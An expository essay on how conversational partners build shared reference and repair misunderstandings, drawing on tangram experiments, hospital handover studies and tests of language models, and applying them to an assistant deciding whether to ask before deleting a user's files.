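Assistants can sometimes collect less data with little loss of accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. People reveal their general outlook many times in a two-hour interview, so a sample of what they say is nearly as good as the whole. But a promise made in a single phone call would be lost if that call were left out. To be sure of catching such promises, an assistant would have to listen to all of the user's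 calls, including those from a colleague who hasn't agreed to be listened to.

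## Taking part in a conversation compared with listening in

Suppose the assistant heard every word of the call in which the user promised a colleague to keep an early draft. Only the colleague could interrupt to ask which draft the user meant. If the two agreed on "the long one", both may know which file that is, while the assistant finds three long drafts in the folder.

An *overhearer* is someone who hears or reads a whole conversation but cannot take part in it. Assistants are often overhearers, because much of a user's context consists of emails, meeting transcripts and message threads in which people were talking to one another. If understanding depended only on the words, an assistant with the full record would understand as much as the people who took part. Experimenters can test this by giving two listeners the same words and letting only one of them reply.

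### How two people settle on a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of Stanford students arrange 12 abstract black figures. The figures came from tangram, a Chinese puzzle in which players make pictures from seven simple shapes, and none had an obvious name. The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen. One, the *director*, had the figures in a target order and described them one at a time so that the other, the *matcher*, could put an identical set in the same order. Both could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the figures in a new order each time. The matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures.

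One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth, "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the last.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this with a cycle of presenting and accepting. The director presents a description. The matcher either accepts it, by saying "okay" or letting the conversation move on, or shows that something is wrong. In that case, one of them corrects, extends or replaces the description, and the other judges the new version. They repeat this until both believe that the matcher has understood well enough. The share of placements that took the simplest form, a single description followed by something like "okay", rose from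 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

Matchers did much of this work. In the first round, they asked for more description in 36% of placements, and in 37% they suggested a detail and asked the director to confirm it. One director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed, and in the next round called the figure "the guy pointing to the left", a name that suited the matcher because it was the matcher's own.

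A director needs fewer words when fewer figures are left, which is a simpler explanation for some of the shortening. Descriptions got shorter as each round went on, by 4.6 words per position in the first round but only 0.4 in the last, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. By the last round, the pair had a name for each figure that worked wherever in the round the figure came up.

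Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why directors don't avoid all this by starting with a complete description. Directors have little time to plan, a complete description may be too complicated to follow, and they don't know in advance which description the matcher will accept. So the pair tries to minimize their combined work, which is often least when the director offers a rough description and the matcher objects if necessary. A user who types a short request and expects the assistant to ask if it is unclear is sensibly doing the same.

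Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, call the result of such an exchange a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between two people on how to think of a thing. Pacts differ between pairs, so one tangram figure was "the rice bag" to some people and "the whale" or "the stretched-out stop sign" to others. People also keep to a pact after the reason for it has gone. In one experiment they describe, pairs picking out one shoe among three called it "the dress shoe". When the other two shoes were removed, most went on saying "the dress shoe", though "the shoe" would have been enough. They tended to drop the longer name when they got a new partner.

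It is less certain how much of the shortening depends on the listener's replies. In 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer compared speakers who had a responsive partner with speakers who talked into a tape recorder for someone to hear later. Clark and Bangerter report that descriptions fell from ten words to two with a responsive partner and did not shorten at all without one. Catchpole (2006), in the thesis *Interaction in dialogue*, reports that the same study found some shortening in both cases but much more with feedback. On either account, speakers shorten their descriptions mainly when a listener shows that the shorter ones are understood.

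### Hearing every word without being able to reply

Schober and Clark added overhearers to the matching task in 1989. The overhearers listened to the whole conversation and tried to put the same figures in order, but could not speak to the director. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, summarise the results:

| Listener | Correct placements |
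|---|---|
| Matchers, who could reply | Nearly all |
| Overhearers from the first round | About 80% in round 1, about 90% by round 4 |
| Overhearers who started with round 3 | 68–73% |

The late starters did worst even when they could stop and restart the recording. They had missed the rounds in which the pair worked out what each name meant, and by round 3 the director was using names like "the whale" without explaining them. An assistant that joins a project halfway and can read only the last month of messages has the same difficulty.

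But missing history cannot explain why overhearers who listened from the beginning got a fifth of the figures wrong in the first round. Speed may be part of the reason, since overhearers sometimes worked out a description only after the pair had moved on, and then fell behind. A more general explanation is that the director stopped describing a figure once the matcher was satisfied, whether or not an overhearer had understood. The recorded conversation therefore contained only as much description as that matcher needed.

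A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let *p* be the chance that any one description works for any one listener, and suppose the director keeps trying new descriptions until the matcher understands. The matcher then always gets the figure right in the end. The conversation stops after *n* descriptions with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and an equally able overhearer has failed to understand all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding up these cases for every *n* gives

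P(overhearer understands) = 1 / (2 − *p*).

If three-quarters of descriptions work for any given listener, the overhearer gets 1/1.25, or 80%, of the figures right. The person taking part in the conversation gets 100% right, even though both are equally able and hear the same words, only because that person controls when the description ends.

The match with Schober and Clark's 80% is partly luck, since nobody measured *p* and the model is simplified. It assumes that what confuses the matcher is unrelated to what confuses the overhearer, but some descriptions would confuse almost anyone. The matcher's questions about those would help both listeners, which makes the gap smaller. The model also assumes that matchers notice every misunderstanding. The Mandarin speakers in the study by Lau and colleagues often did not, and when a matcher wrongly says "okay", neither listener gets a further explanation.

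Other experiments support the idea that a matcher's questions can help an overhearer by accident. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes a study by Fox Tree in which overhearers identified abstract shapes better after listening to two people discuss them than after listening to one person describe them. The same paper describes a follow-up that traced the benefit to the dialogues offering more than one way of seeing a shape. Catchpole replicated the basic result. Likewise, an assistant would probably learn more from a thread in which two people argued over which drafts to keep than from notes that one of them dictated.

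Outside the laboratory, overhearers are also at a disadvantage because they are often busy with something else. *Remembering conversation in group settings* points out that speakers say less to a distracted partner and change what they talk about, perhaps to make things easier, but do not adjust to an overhearer's distractions. An assistant reading a transcript is not distracted in this way. It can also reread the beginning after seeing the end, which a person listening live cannot do.

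Someone who thinks enough context makes asking unnecessary could reply that these results reflect the limits of human listeners. In the model above, an overhearer who could make sense of every description would get every figure right. That reply is fair when the words and the visible objects together pick out one answer. A better reader might see at once that the same figure could be described as both a whale and a bag of rice. But "the long one" might mean the draft with the most pages or the one with the longest chapter. If the user and the colleague settled which they meant in an earlier, unrecorded conversation, the assistant can only guess.

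### What speakers assume about someone who was listening

Schober and Clark measured what an overhearer understands. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, looked at how a speaker treats an overhearer who later becomes a partner. Each of 32 directors did six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second. While the first pair talked, the second matcher did one of four things. Some sat silently beside the director and could see the director's figures. Others, with the director's knowledge, watched the figures and heard the conversation on a monitor in the next room. A third group sat in the same room but could not see the figures, and the rest did an unrelated task elsewhere.

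The table compares the last round played with the first matcher to the first round played with the second. In a familiar reference, such as "the ice skater" or "stair climber", the speaker treats the name as already settled, unlike in "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs".

| What the second matcher had done | Time for the round | Director's words per figure | Familiar references |
|---|---|---|---|
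| Sat beside the director | 44 s → 70 s | 9 → 15 | 81% → 86% |
| Watched and listened from the next room | 55 s → 128 s | 11 → 23 | 89% → 50% |
| Listened without seeing the figures | 50 s → 217 s | 10 → 46 | 93% → 18% |
| Did something else | 48 s → 196 s | 8 → 30 | 83% → 10% |

The people who watched on a monitor in the next room had seen and heard the same things as the people beside the director, and the directors knew it. Directors still explained more to those who had watched from the next room. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think this is because a director could not be sure that someone in another room was paying attention and trying to follow. The director could see the face of a person at the same table, and that person had visibly joined in, even without speaking.

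A user has the same doubt about an assistant that can read their inbox. Openly adding the assistant to an email thread might make the user treat it more like the person at the table, but an experiment with students and paper figures doesn't show this directly. The experiment's comparison is also weaker because the monitor group were students at Wesleyan University and the others were at Stanford, although the two populations performed alike in the first six rounds.

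Listeners who heard the names without seeing what they referred to got no measurable benefit. Directors spent about as long with these listeners as with complete newcomers, and used 50% more words per figure. Similarly, an assistant given a meeting transcript without the slides people were pointing at might have a list of names and little idea what they refer to.

The second matchers made few mistakes, whatever they had missed. The error rate over the whole experiment was 2.3% and did not vary significantly between the four groups. By their sixth round, all four groups took between 38 and 49 seconds. Because the second matchers could now reply, their lack of common ground slowed them by a couple of minutes but barely reduced their accuracy. A similar lack led to wrong answers from Schober and Clark's overhearers, who could not reply.

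### Language models as overhearers

Wang and colleagues tested language models as overhearers. They used unpublished transcripts from 2001, in which ten pairs of students had matched pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds each without a mistake. A model received the transcript of a round and 13 numbered pictures, and had to list in order the ten that the director described. The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well out of date.

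The best average for any round was 76.5%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash on the baskets. The three open-weight models never averaged more than 43%. Wang and colleagues stress that no model improved consistently from round to round. That is true across all their tests, but four of the models made some progress when they read the conversations from the start. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 3.5 percentage points per round on the dogs, about as fast as Schober and Clark's overhearers improved, though it started from a lower level. Wang and colleagues didn't test human overhearers on the same task with the same pictures, so the models can't be compared directly with people.

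Further tests suggest that much of the models' difficulty came from handling long transcripts and grids of pictures. Giving GPT-4o one description at a time instead of a whole transcript raised its accuracy on the dogs by 16 points. Giving it all four rounds at once lowered its accuracy on the fourth round of baskets by 26 points. Changing the order of the pictures could also change accuracy substantially. Replacing the conversations with plain summaries of each description had little effect, so the back-and-forth of speech did not cause the models' errors.

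Better models can overcome these weaknesses, and newer ones may already have. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that an AI system cannot understand a conversation from outside. It does show that a model can have the full record without making use of it. Even telling the models the right answers after each round and asking them to reflect on their mistakes did not significantly improve their later scores.

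### Language models as directors and matchers

An assistant that talks to its user is a partner in the conversation, so it could build up shared names as people do. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested this with 89 pairs, each made up of two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or one of each. One partner, the director, described 12 baskets in order, and the other, the matcher, had to pick them out of 16. The partners typed as many messages as they liked and repeated the task for four rounds. The people knew their partner might be an AI but not whether it was.

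| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change in accuracy per round | Change per round in words describing the baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −37 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | −2, not significant |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −37 |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points, not significant | −32 |

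The human pairs were typing, but they behaved much like Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs. Their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, and their descriptions got shorter. One pair eventually called a basket the "scary rodent". Another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which no outsider could interpret just by looking at the basket.

Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies started better than people and then fell to 77% by the fourth round. They first used about three times as many words as the human pairs and did not cut down. Where human matchers wrote "got it", the model repeated the whole description, as in "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". Some pairs asked for confirmation at the end of every turn, whether or not there was any doubt, although the instructions were to confirm when necessary. This is a poor substitute for grounding, because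 the partner can't learn which descriptions are unclear from a question that is asked every time. In ordinary use, by contrast, models tend to check understanding far less often than people do.

The pairs in which a person directs and GPT-5.2 matches are the closest to a user giving an assistant instructions. They needed more words and more turns than any other kind of pair and did not become more accurate. The model could usually find the right basket when another copy of itself described it, so trouble recognizing the baskets is an unlikely explanation. The difficulty must lie mostly in people's descriptions or in the exchange that followed them. In one transcript, a person tried several ways to reach an agreed name while the model kept bringing back terms from earlier rounds.

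Accuracy fell fastest when the model directed. Its descriptions became shorter after the first round, but they reused fewer and fewer words from the previous round, so the matcher had to work out what the new wording referred to. The model also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. That would lower the score even if the partners had good names for every basket, so a failure of common ground does not explain the whole fall.

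Some of the human matchers tried asking the model clarifying questions, then apparently decided it couldn't help and gave up. This is worrying for any product that relies on users to correct it. In a survey afterwards, people rated AI partners below 3 out of 5 on average for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, and human partners between 4.25 and 4.88.

### How much of this depended on the settings?

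Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly, but the prompt asked it to write out some thoughts before each message. They then ran a few more rounds with reasoning switched on, using only pairs of GPT-5.2 copies.

| GPT-5.2 with itself | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in reasoning (18 pairs) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
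| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

There were at most two runs at each setting, and with 12 baskets a single mistake lowers accuracy by about eight points. Even so, the clear decline is gone. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but accuracy is the wrong measure here, since a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. The better evidence for their conclusion is that the pairs stayed wordy and kept repeating their long descriptions even with reasoning on.

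That wordiness may not be a fault when two copies of a model talk to each other. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students shortened their descriptions because talking and listening took effort, whereas a model can produce or read another 30 words with very little computation. But a human partner has to make an effort to read those words, so an assistant that saves its own effort by adding to the user's, or ignores the user's effort, isn't minimising the pair's total work.

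Pairs of different models also did worse than two copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro got half of the baskets right in the fourth round, whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its matcher, GPT-5.2 got only 25% right in the first round and 8% in the last. Again there were no more than two runs of each pairing, and a model that reads the pictures badly would produce the same result. But if the result holds up, part of GPT-5.2's early success with itself came from the two copies describing baskets the same way from the start, which would have left them little to agree on.

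GPT-5.2 was the newest model of its kind when the researchers chose it, and OpenAI has since released several more. A newer model may well keep the baskets in order and remember what it called them. But a test with two copies of the model cannot show whether it would also notice what a particular person finds easy to follow.

### Training models to use shared names

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions. Hua, Wang and Artzi trained language models in 2025 to form agreed expressions in a text-based task, and according to Zeng and colleagues this cut the length of their messages by up to 26%. The trained models also did better than untrained ones on a separate task, answering questions about documents over several turns. In an earlier study by Hua and Artzi, models often understood a partner's shortened descriptions but were worse at producing their own. The most effective prompt in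 that study told models to reuse the same words in shorter and shorter messages. This imitates the result of an agreement without the models checking that their partner has agreed.

Jones and colleagues (2026), whose work Zeng and colleagues also summarise, found that pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds of a tangram task. The partners swapped roles each round and learned after every choice whether it was right, but they could not discuss it. This counts against Zeng and colleagues' broader claim that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground", at least if the claim is meant to apply to language models in general. Regular feedback and more practice may be enough for two models to settle on names.

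Pairs of one person and one model did poorly in Jones's experiment even when the prompt told the model to write more like a human and keep its descriptions short. A short name is useful only to someone who knows what it refers to. If an assistant starts calling the promised file "the March draft" because that is the name in its notes, the user may have to open three files to find out which one it means. The assistant would do better to say "the March draft, with the chapter you cut" at first, and shorten it to "the March draft" once the user does.

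## Conversational repair: how misunderstandings are caught and corrected

Unlike the overhearers, the matchers in the tangram experiments could say when a description had not worked. An assistant can likewise tell its user when a request is unclear, and the user can object when a reply shows that the assistant misread it. Someone who thinks asking is unnecessary might therefore argue that assistants should guess and let users correct the wrong guesses. This approach depends on users noticing misunderstandings and on assistants recovering from them.

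### Who notices and who fixes

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) gave the standard account of repair in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, based on recordings of everyday talk. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no mistake, as when a speaker searches for a name, and leave many real mistakes uncorrected. They also distinguished starting a repair from completing it, since the speaker or the listener can do either.

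| Who notices the trouble | Who fixes it | Example with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The user writes "Delete the March drafts, sorry, the February ones" |
| Listener | Speaker | The assistant asks "Which cover?" and the user answers "The blue one" |
| Speaker | Listener | The user writes "Send it to that printing firm, I forget the name", and the assistant finds the name on an invoice |
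| Listener | Listener | The user writes "before Friday the 12th", and the assistant points out that Friday is the 11th |

Repairs can also fail. In one recording, a man tries to identify someone by mentioning the person's old job at a garage, and then that the person's wife ran off with another man. The listener, a friend, still doesn't know who he means, so the speaker gives up and starts describing the person's car.

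Speakers fix most of the problems in what they say themselves, and listeners leave them room to do it. Schegloff and colleagues describe three children playing tag. Steven counts to ten but says "eleven" instead of "seven". Susan waits until he has finished, then repeats "Eleven?", and when he doesn't see the problem, Nancy repeats it too. He then says "seven", though neither girl had told him the right number. Listeners often wait a moment even after the speaker has finished, and speakers regularly use the pause to correct themselves.

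Typing to an assistant removes some of these opportunities. Users delete their slips before pressing enter, so the assistant doesn't see the hesitation that would tell a listener the speaker was unsure. And if the assistant starts work immediately, a user who adds "not the covers" ten seconds later may be too late.

### Correction after a reply

Some misunderstandings come to light only when the listener replies. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, points out that a reply shows how the listener understood the previous turn, which gives the first speaker another chance to correct a misunderstanding in the third turn. In one example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. He began pointing out shelters, and she told him she meant the roads. Such corrections often start with "no", reject the wrong reading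 ("I don't mean X") and give the right one ("I mean Y"). A user who asks an assistant to check the cover and gets a reply about the image's resolution might write, "No, I mean check the spelling."

Sometimes the listener realises the misunderstanding, but only after the speaker's next turn. A visiting researcher asked a receptionist if she had a calendar, and she reached for the one on her desk. When he asked if she had one that hangs on the wall, she said, "Oh, you want one." Similarly, a user might ask an assistant, "Do we have a print-ready file?" The assistant says yes and gives the page count. When the user then asks whether the printer has confirmed receipt, the assistant can work out that the first question was a request to send the file.

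After that, people usually don't get another chance to find the mistake unless the subject comes up again. Schegloff gives the example of a radio host in the late 1960s who argued with a caller about whether American troops were "there" under the United Nations. The caller meant Korea and the host meant Vietnam. Neither noticed, and they were almost shouting by the end of the call. They discovered the mistake only because the caller rang back with a page reference from the *World Almanac*.

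In the third turn, a user can correct a misreading only if the assistant's reply has revealed it. "Done" reveals almost nothing, whereas "I deleted twelve drafts and moved the alternative cover to the archive" lets the user object to either action. The user also has to understand the reply. Another caller to a radio show, who had lost his driving licence, said he worked in a driving school. The host took him for an instructor and asked what he did at school. The caller didn't understand the question, so he couldn't correct the mistake behind it until the host explained.

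People also let misunderstandings pass. One woman asked her sister whether the sister's husband had not gone golfing after all. The sister thought the question was about her and complained that she wasn't allowed to go boating. The woman sympathised, then asked about the husband again as if for the first time. An assistant that looks only for phrases like "No, I mean" would miss this kind of correction. Users may rephrase a request because the first answer was wrong, and their silence does not necessarily mean they approve.

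Guessing first can still work well for a draft email or a summary, which the user will read anyway and can easily ask to change. It works badly for permanent deletion, because the user's correction in the third turn comes after the files are gone.

### How to word a question

Alternatively, the assistant can signal a problem before it acts, as listeners often do. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded informal conversations between relatives and friends in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners mainly used the same three forms of signal, which on average made up 92% of cases.

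| Form | Example from conversation | Average length in characters | Example for the folder request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 | "Can you clarify?" |
| Request about one part | "Who?" | 10.4 | "Which drafts?" |
| Offer of a candidate reading | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | "The ones from before June?" |

People asking for clarification tend to use the most specific form of request they can. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that the chance of an open request is 39% in ordinary conditions and rises to 76–78% when there is noise, two people talk at once or the listener is busy with something else. If an open request fails, the chance that the next one is also open falls to 17%. Schegloff and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in English. A listener who heard that someone's cousin taught "there" first asked "Where?", then "Columbia?", and then "You mean Manhattan?"

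A listener could save effort by always saying "Huh?" and making the speaker repeat everything. A listener who instead says what they think the speaker meant puts in more effort, but the speaker often needs to say only "yeah". As a result, the listener's question and the speaker's answer together were on average no longer than the turn they repaired, though they were 1.7 times as long as randomly chosen turns. The researchers measured length in written characters, which correlates closely with speaking time.

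A good clarifying question therefore shows what the assistant has already understood and asks only about the rest. Suppose a user writes, "Clear out the old drafts before Friday's release." The request has 49 characters, including spaces, while the question "Archive them, as last time?" and the answer "Yes" total 30 characters. "Could you give me more details about what you'd like me to do?" is longer than the request and makes the user restate it. An assistant also has less reason than a person to ask an open question, because it reads the request without noise or distraction.

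These findings come from casual talk, so they do not show how much an assistant should ask before deleting files. Assistants also often ask about something the user never said, whereas many repairs in conversation deal with words the listener misheard. But people do ask about missing details. For example, when a speaker mentioned a garage sale without saying where it was, the listener asked "Where?"

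Offering a candidate reading also has a drawback, because it is easy to accept. If the assistant asks, "Delete everything from before June?", a user in a hurry may say yes without thinking of the promise to the colleague. A specific question helps only if the assistant can tell roughly where the problem is, and here it can't.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Dingemanse and colleagues could count only the problems that listeners signalled, but listeners are often wrongly confident that they have understood. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* points out that research on repair rarely checks whether people end up understanding each other. It is therefore unclear how many misunderstandings repair corrects.

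A repair that seems to work can still leave a mistake behind. In an example from the same paper, Y. Bassok was booking a ticket by phone, and the travel agent asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", which she heard as "why", so she explained why she needed them. He realised what had happened, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out B-A-S-S-O-K. She said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass, apparently having heard the last two letters as "OK".

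Misunderstandings also went unnoticed in the hospital handovers where interns often disagreed about what was most important. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) asked the departing interns to predict what the arriving interns would list for each of 72 patients. The most important item failed to get across for 60% of the patients, and in those cases the departing intern believed they had communicated it.

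The interns worked in better conditions than those in many hospitals. They used a room set aside for handovers, and more experienced doctors supervised them, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). The two interns also disagreed about the reasons given for 60% of the items, which a difference in priorities alone would not explain.

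The arriving interns picked up 65% of to-do items and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of items that were just knowledge about the patient. If assistants also pick up instructions better than facts, which the study did not test, a user would do better to write "keep the draft with the extra chapter" than to just mention having promised it to someone. That would not help a user who has forgotten the promise.

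### Restating what one has heard

When listeners restate what they heard, even if it seemed clear, the speaker can catch misunderstandings the listeners haven't noticed. Restating is the last step of I-PASS, a patient handover method whose initials stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions before and after nine hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.4 minutes per patient before, 2.5 after). Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had easier patients in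 the second period.

The trial cannot show how much of this improvement came from restating, because the hospitals made other changes at the same time. Doctors also began giving more complete information in speech and in writing, attended a two-hour workshop, practised with role play and got feedback from senior staff. No group used restating alone, or the rest of the programme without it.

Differences between the hospitals don't settle the question either. Restating became significantly more common at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. Some of the other three may have had too few cases to show an improvement, or may have followed the programme less consistently.

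Doctors seem to restate little of what they hear in a handover unless they are told to. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, all the participants asked questions when they received a handover, which dealt with the problems they noticed. Only one summarised what they had heard, and for only one patient, so they did little to find problems they had missed.

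An assistant can restate a request in a second or two, but the restatement is useful only if it is more specific than the original. If a user asks it to "clear out" some "old" files, for example, the assistant can reply "I'll permanently delete these twelve files" and list their names, so the user can see how it has interpreted both terms.

The list might also remind the user of the promise, because it would include the colleague's draft by name. The assistant would not need to suspect that the file was special. This is an advantage over a specific question, but it works only if the user reads the list, and someone who approves a similar list after every release may stop reading.

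### Whether language models recover

To correct a misunderstanding, an assistant has to notice it and then abandon its first interpretation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested this with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The researchers split complete instructions, such as arithmetic problems and programming tasks, into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Another model, playing the user, then supplied at most one further detail per turn.

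Models averaged 90% with complete instructions and 65% when the details came gradually. In the gradual case, they tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on their earlier answers after new details arrived. Their best attempts were only a little worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger.

The experiment does not show how models respond to a correction such as "No, I mean the roads", because the simulated users' job was only to supply the next detail. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also out of date. On the other hand, the simulated users always supplied every necessary detail in the end, which real users may not do.

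Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the drop on a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to mean, rather than on a lack of capability. They report a method that significantly reduces the drop. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a capability, since working out what someone wants from several messages is itself one. But if they are right, handling the conversation better could help even without a stronger model.

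Once a conversation has gone wrong, the assistant can start again and lose what it got right, or continue and risk repeating the mistake. *Talk Is Cheap, Communication Is Hard* (2026) found a similar tension when pairs of models negotiated over shared resources. Single models could identify the best division, but pairs consistently failed to reach it. They coordinated worse without a shared history, but a long history could also cause problems.

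Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a method for finding an assistant's earlier misreading and removing it while keeping its other interpretations. In their example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant searches for one that leaves before 6 p.m. The user rejects the flight it suggests, but the assistant cannot tell from the rejection which of its earlier interpretations was wrong.

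The method considers everything the user might want and checks which interpretations would exclude it. The probability that interpretation *i* is wrong is

*c*ᵢ = Σₓ *b*(*x*) × [1 − ℓᵢ(*x*)],

where *b*(*x*) is the probability that the user wants *x*, and ℓᵢ(*x*) is 1 if the interpretation allows *x* and 0 if it rules *x* out.

Suppose the assistant has assumed that the user wants a non-stop flight that leaves before 6 p.m. and costs less than $800. After the rejection, it considers three possibilities, all under $800:

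| What the user might want | Probability | Assumptions that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A non-stop evening flight | 60% | Departure time |
| A morning flight with one stop | 30% | Non-stop |
| An evening flight with one stop | 10% | Departure time and non-stop |

The departure time is then wrong with a probability of 60% + 10% = 70%, and "non-stop" with a probability of 30% + 10% = 40%. These add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong. If the highest probability is low, the assistant keeps its interpretations. If it is very high, the assistant drops the interpretation most likely to be wrong without asking. In between, it offers that interpretation to the user for confirmation, for instance with "Did you want to leave before 6 p.m.?"

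In free-form conversations on four kinds of task, the method reached the right answer in 46–79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative tested. In a separate test with deliberately introduced errors, the interpretation it ranked as most suspect was wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In about a quarter of those conversations, the interpretation it ranked as most suspect was correct, so an assistant has good reason to check with the user before dropping it.

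Morosini and colleagues assumed that these checks always produced the right answer, but a real user might agree too quickly. The method also works only if what the user actually wants is among the possibilities the assistant considers. Above all, it starts only when the user rejects something. The user who forgot the promise would have no reason to reject the assistant's work until the colleague asked for the draft.

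## Undecided wants and permission to act

In the flight example, the user had wanted an evening flight from the start, so there was a definite preference for the assistant to infer when the user rejected a suggestion. The alternative cover in the drafts folder is a harder case. The user hasn't made a decision about it, so the assistant couldn't find one even with a perfect understanding of every file, email and phone call. This is a problem for the argument's first premise, that the user has a settled want before asking.

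### Wants that depend on the question

People often form a preference while answering a question about it, instead of reporting one they already had. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls this one of the main themes of two decades of research on decisions. Some of the evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average, such as these:

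| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

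Carelessness does not explain these mismatches. The students picked the safe bet about half the time, so if they had one fixed preference and made random slips, the mismatches would have gone both ways about equally often. They picked the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and picked the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the poor odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

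Fourteen other students played for real money, after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Six reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. An experimenter then pressed these 11 to be consistent. Six soon changed an answer, and three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the long shot at the high price they had set, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, and buy that back at the low price they had set. One student whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed would have lost 150 points each time this cycle was repeated. Two students refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

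An observer with a complete record of one of these students could predict both answers and still be unable to say which bet the student wanted. But the bets in each pair were almost equally good, so the result doesn't extend to every choice. Few people would reverse a preference for winning $4 over winning four cents. What people want probably depends most on which question they are asked when the options are close in value or unfamiliar, and the options for the cover may be both.

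### Meanings that two people settle together

What a request means can also remain open until someone replies. In *Using Language* (1996), Herbert Clark argues that "communicative acts are inherently joint acts", in which both speaker and listener take part. *Joint Meaning* (Carassa and Colombetti, 2009) illustrates his view with a boss, Barry, who asks an employee, Evelyn, whether she is free tonight, hoping to invite her to dinner. She says yes and suggests working on the draft of their project. Barry hesitates, then agrees. On Clark's account, they have together construed his question as a proposal to work.

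Carassa and Colombetti object that Barry's intention is a fact about Barry, which Evelyn cannot negotiate. In their account, he meant one thing privately, and the pair then committed to a *joint meaning*. This commitment creates obligations, so if Evelyn changes her mind before half past eight, she ought to call Barry and give a reason.

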